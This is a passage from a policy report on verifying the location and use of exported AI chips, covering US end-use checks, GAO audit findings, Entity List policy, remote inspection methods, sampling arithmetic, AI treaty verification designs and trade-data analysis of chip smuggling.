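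The two governments reached a fuller understanding in April 2004. A US fact sheet, *JCCT outcomes and signing descriptions* (2004), describes procedures for the visits and a channel for consultation on problems. *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) reports that Kenneth Juster, who ran BIS, told reporters that October that his teams now made visits on the agreed schedule without resistance and had found no diversion. He was speaking only six months after the agreement, and Commerce officials had told GAO that China limited the number of checks each year. Finding no diversion in a small number of scheduled visits is weak evidence about the shipments that nobody checked.

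Juster said that countries could expect more flexible licensing if they gave access, but not if they denied it or made it very difficult. In a joint review of the understanding (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006), both governments called its full implementation essential to expanding civilian trade in high technology.

Other host governments set easier terms for inspections. When GAO examined the subject, Russia and Hong Kong did not require notice of a check, although Russian state bodies sometimes wanted advance clearance. India had turned inspectors away from some sites but admitted them to every facility they asked to see in May 2003. Access seems to have depended more on each government's relations with Washington than on the goods being checked.

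A company's consent could not replace its government's. Under the original Validated End User scheme, BIS later let exporters send certain goods without a licence to Chinese companies it had screened. The companies agreed to on-site reviews, but according to eWeek, GAO found that the Commerce Department had reached no agreement with China on conducting them. EUBAM, by contrast, had government consent but no clear right to enter private warehouses.

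By 2022 American officials were complaining about China again. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former BIS official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the Chinese ministry had routinely constrained checks and sometimes gave inspectors only half a day for one. Half a day may be enough to examine a single machine tool, but not to open many racks in a large data centre.

### What a favourable result meant

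The largest public review of individual checks is still GAO's audit of fiscal years 2000 to 2002. The Commerce Department approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern in that period and completed 428 post-shipment checks, about 6%. Inspectors rated 82% of the checks favourable.

GAO read the trip reports and found that in 62 of the favourable cases, more than one in six, no inspector had seen the item. In some of these cases the item was portable, or the buyer had built it into another product. In January 2003 agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal cameras for sales demonstrations. All but one of the cameras were elsewhere in the country, but the agents accepted the company's account and rated the check favourable.

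In 104 of the 428 cases, the inspectors visited the importer instead of the company that used the goods, and they rated 57 of those cases favourable. The equivalent today would be to visit a server reseller in Singapore, look through its invoices and conclude that a data centre in another city had installed the chips.

Inspectors also lacked technical training. Of the 26 agents who answered GAO's survey, over three-quarters had received no training in fields such as electronics, telecommunications and information security. Those fields accounted for 89% of the checks in countries of concern. GAO reported that in February 2003, by contrast, government engineers spent a day studying semiconductor manufacturing tools before inspecting some in China, and were able to determine that the company had complied with its licence.

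Almost every licence carried conditions, such as a ban on military use or on connecting a computer to a wide-area network. But only 5 of the 25 companies that GAO visited had a copy of the conditions. When GAO asked one Indian company for them, the company produced its sales contract. Nine of the 25 said that inspectors had neither asked about compliance nor tried to verify it.

Unfavourable checks had limited consequences. The Commerce Department placed 53 companies on an internal watch list after 81 such checks worldwide, but the companies could still receive licences. A senior official described an unfavourable check as the opinion of two individuals. Officials also said that no closed enforcement case had begun with a check. The department replied that GAO expected too much of the checks and undervalued their help with later licensing decisions. GAO and the department could both be right,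 since a check may help an official decide about the next sale without producing evidence fit for a court.

High and low success rates are both hard to interpret, because officials choose which cases to check. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme does similar checks on arms exports. Just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. It does not follow that buyers misuse almost a third of all American arms exports.

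### Attaching a cost to refusal

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its policy on governments that block checks. It already kept an Unverified List of foreign companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm through a check. Under its *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), a host government's sustained lack of cooperation can now also put a company on the Entity List, which is much more damaging.

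An accompanying memorandum set the timetable, which JD Supra describes:

1. BIS requests a check, and the host has 60 days to let it happen.
2. If it has not happened by then, BIS begins the process of putting the company on the Unverified List.
3. Once BIS has listed the company because of the host's lack of cooperation, a second period of 60 days starts.
4. If BIS still cannot complete the check, it begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

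Being on the Unverified List is mostly a nuisance for a company. Sellers can no longer use licence exceptions when exporting to it, must get a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no licence, and must file an electronic record of every shipment. The Entity List can cut a company off from American technology altogether. A committee of several government departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

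The rule allows BIS to treat a company as a "significant risk" because of circumstances outside the company's control. A laboratory willing to admit inspectors can lose its suppliers because a ministry did not answer a letter. This is hard on the laboratory, but it gives it a reason to press the ministry, which BIS cannot compel to act.

BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List that day, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and several universities. It removed nine others that it had verified. For organisations already on the list, the second 60-day period began at once, as Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* notes. In December 2022 BIS took about two dozen Chinese organisations off the list after China allowed checks to go ahead. It moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List because Russia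 had not allowed them. The threat seems to have worked on China, whose companies still wanted to buy American goods, but not on Russia, which the United States had already largely cut off.

The policy would probably work well on a large data centre in Malaysia that needs new chips every year. It is less effective against smugglers, who can abandon a listed front company and register another. An international mission could copy it only by reporting refusals to the countries that make the chips, which could agree in advance to stop sales to any site that refused an inspection.

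### Officers, checks and money up to 2026

BIS does more checks than it did twenty years ago, but its licensing work has grown faster. The 2004 figures come from Juster's speech, and the later ones from the findings in a House bill, H.R. 4505, as reproduced on Congress.wiki.

| | Fiscal year 2004 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications | over 15,000 | over 45,000 |
| End-use checks | about 600 | over 1,400 |
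| Countries with checks | close to 100 | 60 |
| Officers resident abroad | 5 | 11 |
| Checks per 100 applications | about 4 | about 3 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because one licence can cover many items and BIS also checks goods that need no licence. The bill's sponsors noted that officers often covered several countries each and that dozens of countries had no officer assigned.

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that post-shipment checks covered less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. GAO's earlier figure of 6% was a share of licences, so the two figures do not show that coverage fell. By either measure, BIS has checked only a small share of exports to the countries it worries about most.

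The shortage extends beyond China. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that a lack of money had limited checks in countries where companies were known to pass semiconductors on to Russia. Checks might be most useful there, because the goods can enter lawfully and then leave again.

Congress roughly doubled the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) funding between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, before the current expansion, and the agency's funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the agency requested $239 million for its defence-related work alone, about twice the fiscal year 2024 level. It planned to spend much more on enforcement at home and abroad and on licence reviews. The administration has requested $450 million for the whole agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar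 and Grunewald think even that would not fully close the gap in resources.

If BIS got the 65 or more foreign officers it has asked for, and the number of checks per officer stayed at the 2024 level of about 127 a year, the total would be roughly 8,300 checks a year. This would be a sixfold increase, but the checks would be spread over every kind of controlled export, and the estimate assumes that host governments would agree to more visits.

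Outsiders may soon be able to judge the programme better. A 2025 law requires BIS to report annually to congressional committees on its end-use checks, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

### Cameras, guided tours and return requests

Because of the cost of sending inspectors, Avellar and Grunewald consider ways to check a chip's location without a visit. BIS or accredited private auditors could carry out all of these checks.

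| Method | Already in use? | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
| Auditor-directed video walkthrough | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |

"High" means even a well-funded buyer with state backing would struggle to evade the method. "Medium" means a sophisticated buyer could evade it. These ratings are the authors' judgement, and no one has tested them by experiment.

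Fixed cameras have a long history in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering. UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at stands for testing missile engines. In a data centre, each camera would hold a cryptographic certificate to prove that the footage came from that device. Each would also be in view of another camera, which would record anyone who interfered with it. Auditors could add laser scanners that detect movement around the racks.

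The main risk raised in the paper is that an operator could replace the live video with AI-generated footage. Encrypted video, unexpected requests to staff and the lasers would make this harder, because the operator would have to fool several systems at once. Equipment is another difficulty, because the IAEA's cameras are not sold commercially and the paper could not establish whether the best ordinary model it found records its location and the time in the footage. Even genuine footage shows only the outside of a server, so an operator could remove the chips during a repair and leave the case in place.

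In a video walkthrough, a member of staff carries a camera through the building while an auditor abroad gives directions. The auditor might ask them to turn left, hold up a code, or open a particular rack and read out the serial numbers. This needs no permanent equipment, and auditors could use it to follow up a suspicion quickly. But the company controls the camera and knows the building. If the connection drops as the camera reaches the rack in question, the auditor cannot tell whether the signal failed or the company cut it to hide a missing server.

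Under a random return request, BIS would pick a serial number from a chip register and tell the owner to send that chip to the nearest US embassy, consulate or commercial office within perhaps 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would examine the chip and return it. If the chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or did not arrive, BIS would investigate or send inspectors.

Data centres already replace faulty chips, so pulling one from a working server need not be very disruptive. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare. The harder requirements fall on the government, which would need the register, secure storage at its embassies, and staff who could spot a copied serial number or a replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk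 of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

The "High" rating for this method may be too high. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so someone could carry a single chip back from China and post it in Malaysia before the deadline. Under the proposal, owners would use an established courier to reduce the risk of shipment from another country, but a courier knows only where it collected the parcel. The method should work better against an owner who has sold the chips and lost contact with the buyer. It would also work better if BIS asked for many chips at once, since bringing back fifty chips is much harder than bringing back one.

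With return requests, a mission without enforcement powers would not have to enter private buildings. It would need only an office in the country and a contract that obliged owners to respond. Timed replies from chips to landmark servers would need even less access. Avellar and Grunewald would use them as the routine check, with video as a periodic confirmation and visits for high-risk sites or unexplained results.

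### The lesson from Iraq

All of these methods rely on declarations. Inspectors go to the address on the licence, cameras film the hall the operator has named, and a return request can select only registered chips. Avellar and Grunewald warn against relying on declarations, citing the IAEA's experience in Iraq. In the 1980s the agency mainly checked nuclear material at facilities that states had declared, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

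The IAEA then moved to what it calls a state-level approach, in which it considers a wide range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities and fits its inspections to that country. Avellar and Grunewald want inspections of AI chips to be part of a similarly broad system, which would look for evasion as well as check companies' declarations.

A Malaysian operator might declare a hall with 2,000 chips and pass every inspection there while running another 5,000 in an unmarked building across the city. Inspecting the hall more often would not reveal the other building. An inspector would need evidence from elsewhere, such as an electricity bill, a customs record or a call from a former employee.

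## What sampling theory and treaty designs predict

Two inspectors could not read every serial number in a hall of 2,000 chips in a day, so they would check some at random. Probability theory shows how many they need to check to have a good chance of detecting missing chips. Proposed international AI agreements depend on the same arithmetic, because they would have inspectors track chips across whole countries.

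### How many chips to check

Suppose a fraction f of the chips on a list has gone missing. An inspector who picks one serial number at random will find that chip in its place with probability 1 − f. If she makes n independent picks, she will find all of them in place with probability (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. Her chance of discovering at least one missing chip is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

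If a fraction f of items are in violation, an inspector who wants a probability P of finding at least one violation needs a random sample of n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f) items, rounded up. For a 95% chance, n is close to 3/f when f is small, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − f) is about −f.

| Share of chips missing | Sample for a 95% chance of discovery | Sample if inspectors recognise only half of the substitutes |
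|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The last column accounts for operators who sell the chips and leave replicas in the racks. If an inspector recognises a share r of the replicas she examines, her chance of finding a problem with each pick is f × r instead of f. If she recognises only half of them, she therefore needs twice as large a sample. This assumes that her mistakes vary from chip to chip. If the same forged label fools her every time, r is zero and no sample is large enough, so she would do better to examine fewer chips with a stronger test.

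The sample needed to detect a given percentage loss hardly depends on the size of the stock. Checking 299 chips gives about a 95% chance of detecting a 1% loss, whether the stock is 10,000 chips or a million. But 1% of a million is 10,000 chips, enough for a large AI project. To have a 95% chance of detecting that 100 chips were missing from a stock of a million, an inspector would need to check about 30,000.

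The formula also assumes that she could pick the same chip twice. In practice she would not, and the exact result is the hypergeometric form. If M of the N chips on the list are missing, it is:

P = 1 − C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 10,000 chips with 100 missing, the exact form gives a sample of about 294 instead of 299, which makes no practical difference. For 400 chips with four missing, it gives 211. For 100 chips with one missing, it gives 95, while the simple formula still gives 299, which is more than the total number of chips. The exact form is worth using once the sample exceeds about a tenth of the list.

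A more serious error can arise when chips go missing together. Smugglers usually want whole servers, and a server often holds eight chips. An inspector at a large site might open 37 servers and check all eight chips in each, 296 in total. If 1% of the servers are missing, her chance of discovering it is 1 − 0.99<sup>37</sup>, or about 31%, because she has made only 37 independent picks. Checking one chip in each of 299 servers would raise that chance to about 95%.

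The inspector must also choose the chips herself, at short notice. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers how an operator might evade random selection. The operator could claim to have shipped the chosen chip out the week before, so Baker suggests that data centres be required to keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them out. The operator could also move undeclared chips from room to room ahead of the inspectors, so some inspectors would have to watch the exits.

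### Chips that are not on the list

Sampling from a chip register can only test the entries on it. If chips in a hidden data centre are registered at other addresses, inspectors who sample those addresses can discover that the chips are missing, but not where they went. If the chips were never registered, no sample will include them, however large it is.

The nuclear record suggests that routine verification rarely fills this gap. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran started mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the agency used exceptional powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the Gulf War.

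### Deterrence when somebody else must punish

When a mission has no enforcement powers, the smuggler suffers a penalty only if the mission detects the diversion and a government or supplier then acts. Let p be the chance of detection, q the chance of action after detection, L the penalty and G the gain from the diversion. A smuggler who cares only about the average outcome will be deterred if:

p × q × L > G

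With invented values of 0.6 for p and 0.5 for q, the chance of a penalty is 0.3, so the penalty must exceed about 3.3 times the gain to deter smuggling. A fine of $3 million would not deter a diversion worth $1 million. This assumes that the smuggler keeps the gain even when caught. If the authorities also confiscated it, an additional penalty of a little over 2.3 times the gain would be enough.

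The chance of punishment is the chance of detection times the chance of action, so a weakness in either is hard to offset. Even with perfect detection, a one in ten chance of action means the penalty would have to exceed ten times the gain to deter a violation. Earlier missions and inspectors often seem to have been in roughly that position. Ukraine opened few criminal cases while EU observers were watching its border, and US officials told auditors that no closed enforcement case had begun with an end-use check. A mission in that position would probably gain more from a firm promise by the chip-exporting countries to act on its reports than from more inspectors.

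Governments may not keep such a promise. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that the IAEA also leaves enforcement to states, mainly by reporting apparent violations to the Security Council. They list possible responses to a broken AI agreement, from sanctions and export controls to cyber or military attacks, and note that these would hurt both sides. A country that stops selling chips to a large buyer, for example, loses the revenue. For ambiguous findings, they suggest milder steps, starting with a request for clarification and going on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips and partial penalties.

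The size of the penalty has a limit too, because a front company can lose only what it owns. But verification can also deter smugglers by making them spend money on concealment, such as replica servers, forged papers and a second building, which reduces G. Avellar and Grunewald therefore consider a method useful even if smugglers can evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. For states, the standard would have to be much higher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on evasion. Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long.

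### What a refusal reveals

Honest sites may also refuse inspections, for example to protect trade secrets. Bayes' rule shows how much a refusal should change an inspector's opinion of a site. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 data centres have diverted chips. Of those, 60% refuse an inspection, as do 10% of the 900 honest ones.

| | Refuse | Admit inspectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have diverted chips | 60 | 40 | 100 |
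| Honest | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 150 data centres that refuse inspection, 60 have diverted chips, so a refusal raises the probability of diversion from 10% to 40%. That is a good reason to investigate but not proof, since most of the sites that refuse have not diverted chips. Agreeing to an inspection lowers the probability to about 5% (40 of 850), even before the inspectors have looked at anything.

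The result depends heavily on how often honest sites refuse. If 30% of them did, a refusal would raise the probability of diversion only to 18%. When China refused all American post-shipment visits in the 1980s and 1990s, the refusals were almost useless as evidence about any particular buyer, because honest and dishonest buyers were equally closed to inspection. A penalty for refusal, such as the threat of a US trade listing, can make refusals more informative by giving honest sites a reason to cooperate. If only 2% of honest sites refused and the dishonest rate stayed at 60%, a refusal would raise the probability of diversion to 77%. In practice, some dishonest sites would also start to admit inspectors and rely on replicas.

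An agreement can avoid some of this uncertainty by making refusal itself a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest. They also note that nuclear verifiers may presume that a state that won't cooperate is hiding a substantive violation. That presumption depends on evidence that honest states rarely refuse. Baker takes the failure of Syria and Iran to answer some IAEA questions about suspected sites as a sign that credible cover stories are hard to invent. But both states had undeclared facilities, so their silence does not show how often an innocent government would also stay silent.

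Inspectors can learn more from a false answer than from a refusal. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought a material to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the material's purpose as acid filtration. A mission with no right to enter a building may still be able to ask a question and compare the answer with documents from elsewhere.

### Accounting for chips from factory to scrap

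*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a chip register to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced chip. Each chip would carry a physical identifier added at the factory, and auditors would check the register to find diversions and decide who was liable. The paper notes that the register would let governments see far more of computing, and suggests limiting it to certain chips or quantities to protect privacy.

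Baker works out what it would take to make such a register reliable under a treaty. States would tell an international organisation about every advanced AI chip, its identifier and its location, and about the machines that make the chips. They would allow data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and scrapping facilities, or briefly in transit between them. Inspectors would then look for each way in which a chip could escape the accounts:

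- A factory makes more chips than it reports. Meters on the machines, purchase records for materials and monitors at the gates could expose this.
- A state builds a secret factory. Satellites might reveal the construction, and suppliers' sales records might show the equipment going there.
- A data centre or warehouse lets chips go. Inspectors would check a random sample of serial numbers and use video cameras between visits.
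- Chips disappear on the road. Cameras could watch the shipment, and inspectors could check for missing chips at the next declared site.
- A recycler reports destroying chips that it has sold. Inspectors would watch the destruction.

A chip could escape all of these checks, but satellites, purchase records and inspections of suspicious sites might still reveal the data centre that used it. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against large hidden stocks of chips.

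He also estimates how many chips inspectors would have to examine, using almost the same formula as above. He assumes that a serious violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips and that the world has 2.5 billion, a deliberately high figure. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of discovering the violation. The IAEA examines perhaps 140,000 items a year and checks another 25,000 seals, so the lower figure is within its present workload and the upper one is about three and a half times that workload.

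The required sample varies greatly with the size of the stock. If there are 10 million chips in the world and a violation involves 10,000 of them, the sample falls to about 2,300. Inspectors could manage that many chips, but they would need access to every country and site on the register.

Baker calls these estimates extremely rough. They mainly show that the number of chips alone does not make inspection impractical. They assume, but do not test, that inspectors would recognise every replica they examined. If inspectors recognised only half, the estimates would double.

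Baker tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable, partly because similar methods worked in nuclear arms control. He finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but notes that they faced at most a few known attempts at serious violation. Even if they caught three out of three attempts, that would be weak evidence, because a system with only a 37% chance of catching each attempt would still do so about one time in twenty. Any violation that went undetected would also be missing from the record.

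### The consent that the designs assume

In each of these treaty designs, the host government has already agreed to a great deal. Scher and Thiergart explicitly assume that governments worldwide are as determined to cooperate as the United States was to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. On that assumption, they roughly rate the feasibility of many verification mechanisms and estimate how long each would take to develop. They rate all of the following as highly feasible.

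| Mechanism | Time needed | What the host must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year | Compulsory reporting by data centres |
| Inspectors count chips and check identifiers | Under 1 year | Entry to data centres |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | Nothing |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances | Under 2 years | A continuous foreign presence or shared cameras |
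| Timed signals to locate chips | 2–4 years | A network connection to each chip |
| Seals and other evidence of tampering | 1–5 years | Access to chips already in use |

A "high" rating is a judgement that something can be done if governments want it, not a forecast that they will agree to it. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. That is much more encouraging for a treaty between willing states than for a mission without powers, which depends on its host for physical access. Satellites can photograph a site without the host's consent, but the images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from other data centres.

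The table gives an estimate of two to four years for timed signals, but Avellar and Grunewald think exporters could start using them within about a year. The estimates differ partly because Scher and Thiergart want a system that could withstand the most capable governments, which might extract a chip's secret key, while Avellar and Grunewald are concerned with violations of export controls.

Baker argues from history that states can be expected to consent. Nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The strongest nuclear verification systems also grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and only later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. These precedents show that governments can accept intrusive checks, but Baker acknowledges that states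 currently give AI security a lower priority and would probably accept less of a burden.

Another way to get consent is to offer access to chips in return. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which only states with a certified system of AI regulation could import advanced chips. The agreement would begin with a register and then add random audits. The leverage could be considerable, because many steps in making AI chips are each controlled by one to three companies, whereas each of the goods on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The leverage would be weaker against a country that could make its own chips or already had enough.

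### Chips sold before the register opened

Baker argues that the system would account for every chip because a chip at an undeclared location must either have come from secret production or have left a declared location, and inspectors would watch for both. But a chip that a company sold lawfully before the agreement may fit neither case, because it came from an openly operating factory and nobody ever declared its location. The diverted chips already in China would be in this category unless China declared them.

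Scher and Thiergart say that millions of AI chips already exist and that, as far as they know, no one has tracked them centrally. They hope that self-reporting, sales records from the few manufacturers, intelligence and whistleblowers would locate a significant fraction. New chips are easier to track because they come from fewer than 20 factories. Baker and colleagues call existing chips a challenge and say only that perhaps many could have their locations and owners checked retrospectively.

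*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a more specific plan. These guarantees would come from a secure processor, placed next to an AI chip, that could monitor or restrict what the chip does. For chips without one, the paper proposes a census based on manufacturers' records and any government registers. Owners would register their chips and could return some of them to have the processor added. The paper predicts that this would reduce unaccounted-for computing power to about the level available from other marginal sources, such as consumer chips, but nobody has carried out such a census.

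A hypothetical example shows how much the census matters. A country has 100,000 AI chips, but its register lists only 80,000. Inspectors check 299 of the listed chips and find them all, so they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the listed chips, or 800, are missing. But they have learned nothing about the other 20,000, so as many as 20,800 chips could be unaccounted for. Raising the register's coverage to 90% would cut that total by 10,000, while checking more of the listed chips could cut it by at most 800.

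The problem shrinks as old chips wear out or become obsolete. If the world's stock doubled every year and the register captured all new chips, unregistered chips would fall from the whole stock to an eighth of it in three years. The unregistered chips would still work, though, and a government expecting an agreement would have reason to buy chips before it took effect.

### Six layers and the weakest link

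Baker and colleagues go beyond location to ask how states could verify what large numbers of AI chips are used for. A verifier would have to establish four things:

- the chips really did the work that their users declared;
- that work complied with the rules;
- declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
- no large stocks of chips exist outside the declared ones.

They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four. One uses security features inside the chips. Another uses devices that record data passing between chips, and a third uses external sensors that measure things like electricity use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

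A violator needs to get past only one of the four checks and will choose the easiest, so the chance of detection is roughly the detection rate of the weakest check. With hypothetical rates of 90%, 90%, 80% and 20%, the system detects about 20% of violations, even though the rates average 70%. If the weakest check is the search for hidden chips, better monitoring of declared data centres will not raise the overall rate.

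Using several layers of verification raises the chance of finding a hidden site. Three independent layers with a 40% chance each would together have a chance of 1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or 78%. Baker and colleagues describe their layers as largely independent, but the three that rely on people could easily fail together. A government that assigned a small, closely watched team to a hidden site would silence potential whistleblowers, coach the staff for interviews and make it harder for spies to recruit an informant. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the danger of small, well-vetted teams.

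The layers need different amounts of cooperation from the host. Intelligence agencies may succeed without it, but an impartial mission could not do their work, and states would be reluctant to let an international body spy on them. A whistleblower programme could also run without the host's help, but it would lose regular private meetings with employees, which Baker and colleagues consider important. The technical layers need access to the chips. Devices outside the chips could be added to existing hardware, though millions might be needed. Relying on features inside the chips might mean replacing insecure chips, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

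The evidence for the six layers comes from a working paper without formal peer review, based on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and the authors' analysis. The authors found plausible answers to every difficulty they identified, but much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined attacker. They expect that states could circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but their effectiveness is unclear.

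The six layers are also meant to detect activity on a larger scale than most smuggling. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of advanced chips running for several months, and their methods need not detect anything smaller. A buyer who diverts 50 servers, or 400 chips, has broken US export rules but could be well below the treaty's threshold. A mission using such a threshold could correctly report that a country was complying with the treaty while many small consignments crossed its border.

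## Risk analysis from trade data, company records and tips

Chips not declared to inspectors have usually still passed through a customs office, a carrier and several companies. Analysts with no right of search can read some of the resulting records from another country. They cannot confirm what is in a crate this way, but they can identify which crates, companies and buildings most deserve one of the few inspections available.

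### Choosing which buyers and shipments to question

If a company in Kuala Lumpur orders 500 AI servers, an analyst would want to know how old the company is, who owns it, what else it does and where it would put the servers. If the servers have already shipped, the bill of lading (or air waybill, for air freight) lists the sender, the recipient and a description of the cargo.

| Warning sign | Where an analyst might find it | Innocent explanation |
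|---|---|---|
| The company is a few months old | Company register | Developers often set up a new company for each data centre |
| It shares a director or address with a restricted firm | Corporate filings, government lists | Registration agents put many firms at one address |
| Its business has no need for AI chips | Website, business registration | It is expanding, or buying for a client |
| It has ordered more chips than its halls can hold | Import records, site visits | The rest are in storage for the next hall |
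| The cargo's weight is missing or its value is suspiciously round | Customs and freight records | A careless clerk |
| The route includes an unnecessary stop | Waybills | Testing, repair or a cheaper flight |

Several warning signs together are much more informative than one. A new company placing a large order is fairly normal in this industry, but one with no building and a director who also runs a server resale business in Shenzhen would be worth a visit.

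Sellers can make most of these checks before shipping. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters use specialised platforms to search corporate filings for links between a buyer and restricted firms. Accredited auditors would then confirm that the exporters did these searches properly. Avellar and Grunewald rate both measures as moderately effective, but give a low rating to comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business.

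Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how a young buyer with large orders can attract suspicion. Founded in 2023, it had imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips. NVIDIA catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That left about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, unexplained. C4ADS (2026), a report by an American research group, also found a network of ultimate owners who might have ties to China.

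NVIDIA later said it had identified substantially all of the products. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that NVIDIA had suspended shipments after Megaspeed did not let it open certain boxes at one site, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. In late November the US government had put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, citing a significant risk of diversion. The government presented no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A suspicious mismatch can justify stopping sales even when there isn't enough evidence for a conviction.

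Analysts can also compare a whole country's imports with its data centres. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1,874 million in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. If these were all eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, about 6,200 servers would need roughly 62 megawatts of power before cooling. An analyst could look for new data centres of about that size. The surge alone is weak evidence of smuggling, because companies were building quickly in Malaysia and buyers expected a new US rule to restrict sales within weeks.

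### Following single consignments

Some customs services release records of individual shipments, which data companies collect and sell. AEOW/INPACT (2025), an investigation by open-source researchers, used such data to trace six shipments of NVIDIA A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. One trail led through Vietnam to a company in Suzhou whose name closely matched that of the Vietnamese exporter.

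C4ADS did this on a larger scale and found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, two Hong Kong companies dominated the imports. One of them traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its rules. Some of the most valuable shipments had no recorded weight, freight cost or insurance, and their declared values ended in several zeros.

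If a trade record omits the weight, an analyst cannot calculate the shipment's value per kilogram, which can help expose a false declaration. An eight-chip server that weighs 130 kg and costs $300,000 is worth about $2,300 per kilogram. If a trader declares a crate of such servers as cables but gives the servers' true value, the value per kilogram is far too high for cables. If he also understates the value, he has to explain why he is sending cheap cables by air.

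Chips may also go through Vietnam for a legitimate reason. Vietnam has facilities that test chips, and a chip may make several trips for testing before a customer receives it. To tell whether a shipment was for testing, an analyst would check whether the recipient tests chips and whether the chips went back to the company that sent them.

Chinese procurement records gave C4ADS better evidence about end users. Between July 2025 and January 2026, universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips for $1.7 million, mostly as part of much larger contracts and through companies without credentials. The buyer names the chip in these records, so they require less inference than freight routes do.

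Those purchases come to about $30,000 a chip. At that price, the 50 shipments contained around 450 chips, a tiny number compared with estimates of total smuggling. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. Smugglers who name the chip on a customs form are probably less careful than most. The countries that appear in the findings may also be misleading, because routes through countries that keep their shipment records secret would not show up.

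### Servers from Malaysia to China

An analyst using mirror statistics compares one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports and considers what could explain the difference. This doesn't require identifying each shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

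Smuggling could produce this gap. A trader taking restricted servers out of Malaysia may want to declare them as something else, but the Chinese importer has less reason to do so because, as Epoch AI notes, selling export-controlled chips is legal in China.

Before drawing that conclusion, the analyst has to put the two figures on the same basis:

gap = M − X × (1 + c) × k

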